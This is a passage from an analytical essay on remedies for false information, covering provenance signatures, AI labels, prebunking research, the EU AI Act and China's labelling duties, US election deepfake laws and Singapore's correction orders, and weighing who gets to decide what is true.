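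## Can falsehood be curbed without giving officials power over truth?

China's rules for chatbots also forbid false and harmful information. They don't help the student in Beijing, because the officials who enforce them want people to forget Liu Xiaobo.

Russia went further in March 2022, when it criminalised knowingly spreading false information about its armed forces. That December a Moscow court sentenced Ilya Yashin, an opposition politician, to eight and a half years in prison for a broadcast about the killing of civilians in Bucha, a Ukrainian town that Russian troops had occupied. Journalists and investigators had documented the killings, but the court accepted the defence ministry's denial.

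Anyone who can suppress false statements can also suppress true ones, and may start by silencing the people who would expose the abuse. A remedy for falsehood could therefore create the arbitrary power it was supposed to prevent. But this risk doesn't mean a state should never rule on what is true. Courts do so in every trial for fraud, libel or perjury, and few people call that tyranny. Much depends on who decides, and in those trials both sides present evidence to a judge who usually has no stake in the answer.

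| Remedy | Who decides whether a claim is false |
|---|---|
| Signed records of origin and AI labels | Each viewer |
| Warnings and lessons in advance | Each reader, though someone else chooses the warnings |
| Legal duties to label AI content | Each viewer, though regulators decide what needs a label |
| Bans on election deepfakes | Prosecutors, judges and juries |
| "Fake news" laws such as Singapore's | A minister, then perhaps a court |

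### Signatures, watermarks and labels

A camera that makes signed records of origin computes a short code, called a hash, from each photograph. Changing a single pixel would change the hash. The camera uses a secret key to sign the hash together with details such as the time. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and editing software can add a signed entry for each later change. If whoever photographed Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest had used such a camera, this check would have distinguished the original from the version altered to show her crying.

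Failing the check is only weak evidence of fakery, though. Most genuine footage has no signature, and taking a screenshot or uploading a file to a platform often removes one. A staged scene or a real photograph with a false caption can also have a valid signature. In September 2025 a photographer discovered that one Nikon camera's multiple-exposure mode would sign a picture the camera had not taken, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued.

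Watermarks such as Google's SynthID identify AI content rather than originals. A watermark may survive a screenshot, but it exists only if the generator's developer adds it, and a propagandist can use a generator that doesn't add watermarks.

This makes a missing label easy to misread. Suppose that of 1,000 pictures, 700 are real photographs, 240 are harmless AI images and 60 are AI images meant to deceive. Harmless creators label 90% of theirs and deceivers label 10%. That leaves 778 pictures without a label, and 54 of them are deceptive:

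Before labels: 60 / 1,000 = 6%

Unlabelled pictures: 54 / 778 ≈ 7%

The chance that an unlabelled picture is AI-generated has fallen from 30% to 10%, but the chance that it is a deceptive fake has risen slightly, so viewers are wrong to trust a picture because it has no label.

Visible labels reduce belief in the fakes that carry them. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI images, some of them labelled. In the first of two experiments, a label saying the image was AI-generated lowered belief in the post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, and one saying it had been manipulated lowered belief by 0.27. In the second, a label saying the image was AI-generated and possibly misleading lowered belief by 0.34. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would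 share or like the post.

The experiments used only misleading posts, so they could not detect any harm to true content. Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged both true and false headlines to be less accurate when they had an AI label. An "AI-generated" label describes how a picture was made, but viewers treat it as a comment on whether to believe the picture. A "misleading" label is more useful to them, but someone has to decide which posts are misleading.

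The International Panel on the Information Environment found that the effects of labels vary widely with their design and context. Valenzuela and Herasimenka warn that a bad label can backfire.

### Warning people in advance

The panel found more consistent results for prebunking, or giving people correct information or a warning before they meet a falsehood. Prebunking lowered the credibility of misinformation by between 0.17 and 0.43 standard deviations. With the smaller effect, the median reader would find a falsehood about as credible as a reader at the 43rd percentile did before; with the larger effect, the comparison is to the 33rd percentile. These effects are useful but modest, and they don't measure whether readers also became more doubtful of the truth.

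Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested prebunking in a survey of 5,432 registered voters during the two weeks before the 2024 US presidential election. GPT-4o warned some of them about one of two rumours, that non-citizens were voting or that the electoral rolls were full of dead people. Nine in ten talked to a chatbot and the rest read an article. A control group received AI-written material about other subjects, such as making a plan to vote. Everybody then read two published articles that promoted the rumours.

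People who had received the warning believed the rumours 0.32 points less than the control group did, on a scale from 0 to 10. About a week after the election, when 4,385 participants answered again, the difference was 0.20 points. Chatbots did not clearly reduce belief more than articles, which are cheaper, but the study had too few article readers to detect a small difference.

The warning also raised confidence in the national vote count by 0.16 points, but no clear effect remained after the election. Donald Trump's victory had a much larger effect, shifting Republicans' confidence relative to other voters' by roughly a full point.

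Belief in rumours on the topic people had not been warned about also fell, by 0.48 points. Linegar and colleagues see this as evidence of broader resistance to misinformation. It could also reflect general suspicion of anyone who reports a problem with an election. The questions covered false rumours rather than real errors by election officials, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations. Some of the chatbot's facts came from a federal agency, so prebunking can still give officials some influence over what counts as true. But people were free to reject the warning, and their beliefs shifted by only a third of a point on average.

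*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* tested a warning about AI-generated information in two experiments with 1,223 people. The warning lowered people's trust in such information but only slightly reduced a misleading AI article's influence on their reasoning. Correcting the article afterwards worked better, but only the warning and correction together removed its influence entirely.

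Advance warnings about particular rumours also require someone to guess which rumours will spread. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) taught people about persuasion strategies instead. They used a language model to help sort the strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. About 65% of the claims invoked someone's authority, and 30% appealed to fear. Truthful warnings about epidemics do both, so the full lesson included a reminder that using a persuasion strategy does not make a claim false.

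In an experiment, 749 American adults each rated how believable 20 claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. The full lesson widened the average gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no lesson, which could easily have been chance. The gap widened by 0.42 points on unfamiliar subjects but hardly at all on familiar ones. Belief in true claims stayed the same, unlike in the Canadian experiment, where a video about deepfakes made people doubt genuine news too.

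The result for unfamiliar subjects is promising because fact-checkers have usually not reached new claims yet. But it is fragile, because people reported their familiarity after the lesson and fewer of those assigned to the lessons on strategies finished the study (85%, against 92% of the others). Guo and colleagues also found that information about the strategies helped a language model write falsehoods that other models, simulating human readers, rated as more believable.

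### Duties to label in Europe and China

The European Union has made labelling a legal duty. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, companies that supply generative AI must mark its output so that software can detect it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Organisations and professionals must visibly label deepfakes they make with AI. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code on how to comply, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*.

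The EU's AI Act forbids hardly any falsehoods. A company may publish a deepfake as long as it labels it and breaks no other law, and people who post one in a personal capacity don't have to label it. Officials must still make some judgments about truth, because the Act defines a deepfake partly by whether it would falsely appear "authentic or truthful". Under guidelines from the European Commission (2026), a realistic picture counts as a deepfake even if its maker did not intend to deceive. The guidelines allow satirists a less obtrusive label, but only if the audience can plainly see that the work is satire.

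The duties are too new to judge by their enforcement, but the picture of Levy Armstrong crying makes a good test case. A European government that posted it would probably have to label it, because the Act covers public authorities. The government could not easily call the picture satire, since many viewers would take it for a real photograph. The Act exempts uses authorised by law for investigating or prosecuting crime, but a mocking post is unlikely to qualify. The penalty is less certain, because the Act lets each member state decide how far to fine its own public bodies.

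The main weakness is that deceivers can ignore the law or use software from elsewhere. The guidelines only encourage platforms to preserve the marks, though the largest platforms have a separate duty to reduce the risks of deceptive content.

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and resemble Europe's in several ways. AI services must add visible labels, along with hidden data that identifies the service and gives the item a reference number. Platforms must check for this data and mark content as suspected AI-generated if they find other signs that AI produced it. A user can ask for a file without the visible label, but the service must then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months.

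Chinese officials present the rules as protection against fraud and rumours, and labels may well help with both. But the rules also make it easier to trace content to a person, so the same technology that could help viewers recognise fakes could help police find satirists in a country that imprisons people for political speech. Under the European guidelines, by contrast, marks concern how content was created and should not process information about its creator.

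Enforcement in China is also hard to check from outside. In June 2025, before the rules took effect, the internet regulator announced that a campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 960,000 items. The campaign covered missing labels, fraud and other banned content, and outsiders cannot tell from the total how many were political.

### American laws on election deepfakes

Minnesota's 2023 law goes beyond labelling. It criminalises sharing a deepfake in the 90 days before an election without the depicted person's consent, if the aim is to hurt a candidate or influence the result. The deepfake must be realistic enough to convince a reasonable person. A state or local candidate who breaks the law can lose the nomination or office, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026).

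In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a video, labelled as a parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris said things she had never said. Elon Musk shared it without the label, and so did Mary Franson, a Minnesota legislator who had voted for the state's deepfake law. She and Kohls then sued to block the law. In February 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that labelled parodies were not deepfakes under the law, so Kohls did not risk prosecution. Franson's unlabelled post might have been illegal, but the court refused to suspend the law because she had waited 16 months to sue. It did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

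The social media company X has also sued. In December 2025 a judge found that X had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*.

California's law, AB 2839, fared worse. It banned deceptive digital content that could harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election, and allowed parody only with a disclaimer. In August 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California struck it down, for reasons given in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). The judge accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. But the law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that flattered one. It also let anyone who received a fake sue over it, so a politician's supporters could have filed many lawsuits against critics.

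California argued that deepfakes spread too quickly for corrections to catch up. The judge cited the other side's evidence that fact-checking tools such as Grok were already working. This part of the ruling is weak because Grok identified AI-generated pictures of a train attack as real.

California also lost in court that month over a second law, which would have required platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported. The state has appealed. A more modest law requires candidates and political committees to disclose AI use in their own ads. That law was still in force when the Los Angeles Times published *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024).

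The judge suggested that California could instead ban only provably false statements about matters such as the date or place of voting. Minnesota already had a similar law. In the 60 days before an election, it prohibited people from knowingly spreading false information to stop others from voting. In August 2026 a federal appeals court stopped the state from enforcing the ban against one group while the group's lawsuit continues.

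The Minnesota Voters Alliance says that people who have left prison but are still under supervision cannot vote. A state statute allows them to, but the group argues that it violates the state constitution. Anoka County had already sued the group for damages and a court order against it. Judge Stras (2026), who wrote the opinion in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, said that the government could not endorse one side of this disagreement and criminalise the other. He added that the state already had contact details for everyone under supervision and could simply tell them that they may vote.

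This argument is persuasive for a disputed point of law, which resembles an opinion more than Arendt's factual truths. It is less persuasive for a message sent on election morning that gives the wrong date, because nobody disputes the date and there is no time to reply. Stras did not rule on such a case, but his reasoning would make a ban on such messages harder to defend. He noted, for example, that Minnesota punished lies that keep eligible people from voting but not lies that encourage ineligible people to vote.

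Officials can sometimes punish a deceiver without ruling on the message. After the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, a jury acquitted Steve Kramer, the consultant who had commissioned them, of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. But the Federal Communications Commission had already fined him $6 million for making the calls appear to come from someone else's number. A phone number is much easier to check than a political claim, and a rule against faking phone numbers gives officials little power over debate.

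### Singapore's correction orders

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act has been in force since October 2019. It lets any minister order a correction to an online statement of fact that the minister considers false, if the minister thinks the order is in the public interest. Usually the author must add a notice with a link to the government's account of the facts. Ministers can also order people to remove a statement or have internet providers block a website. An individual who disobeys a correction order risks a fine of 20,000 Singapore dollars and a year in prison.

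The first four orders, in November and December 2019, all went to opposition politicians, an opposition party or a website critical of the government. In January 2020 the Malaysian group Lawyers for Liberty alleged that Singapore's prison officers used a brutal method to finish an execution if the rope broke. The home affairs minister ordered the group and others who had repeated the claim, including a Singaporean journalist and the news site The Online Citizen, to post corrections. When the group refused, Singapore blocked its website.

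The allegation may well have been false, since it relied on an unnamed prison officer and the government denied it in detail. But it concerned what happens inside a state prison, where the government controls the records and the witnesses, and a member of that government decided which account was true. In the hypothetical death in custody, the interior minister could have used this power against the editor who printed the leaked post-mortem report.

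Defenders of the law reply that a correction order normally leaves the original statement online, so readers can compare it with the government's version and decide for themselves. They also point out that ministers can act within hours, which courts rarely can, and that ministers later issued many orders against false rumours about Covid-19. One minister told parliament that the early orders had gone to political opponents by coincidence. Authors can also appeal to the High Court, and in 2021 the country's highest court upheld the Act and most of the orders it reviewed.

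The first reply is strong, because a correction is much less dangerous than a deletion or a prison sentence. But an author must publish the correction even while appealing, and must ask the minister to withdraw the order before going to court. The Act also gives critics no way to make a minister correct her own statements. Even if every order so far had been accurate, ministers would still hold a power that critics can check only slowly and at their own expense.

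### What a safer remedy would need

Whoever decides that a statement is false should be independent of the people it criticises. A court is usually more independent than a minister, and so is a regulator whom ministers cannot dismiss. Independence also matters at the start of a case, because a lawsuit can exhaust a small group even if the group wins. A law could allow only the person harmed by a fake to sue, as the judge in the California case suggested.

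The author also needs a timely appeal. Stras observed that a temporary order in the last 60 days of a campaign is effectively final, because the election will be over before a full hearing. A fake recording released two days before the vote raises the opposite problem, because it would do its damage before a slow court acted. One compromise would be an emergency order that expires within a day or two unless a judge confirms it after hearing both sides.

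Legal definitions should be narrow enough for people to know what they may say. Singapore's law covers misleading statements as well as false ones, so it can reach the health minister's accurate but misleading remark about waiting lists. It could also reach an accurate complaint about her if she thought it gave the wrong impression. A law limited to provable facts and specific harms would miss most accurate but misleading statements, but that seems better than letting officials judge impressions.

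Finally, the remedy should apply to the government's own speech. While defending the state's deepfake law, Minnesota's attorney general submitted an expert's declaration that contained citations invented by AI. The judge threw out the declaration and said the attorney general was personally responsible for checking what he filed, according to HLLI's *Kohls v. Ellison*.

The UK Statistics Authority is independent of ministers and can publicly rebuke those who misuse official figures, but it cannot silence anyone. In 2017 its chair wrote to Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, that his claim about regaining control of £350 million a week after Brexit was "a clear misuse of official statistics". Johnson rejected the criticism and kept his job. The authority could not make him withdraw the claim, but it also has no power that a minister could use against a critic.
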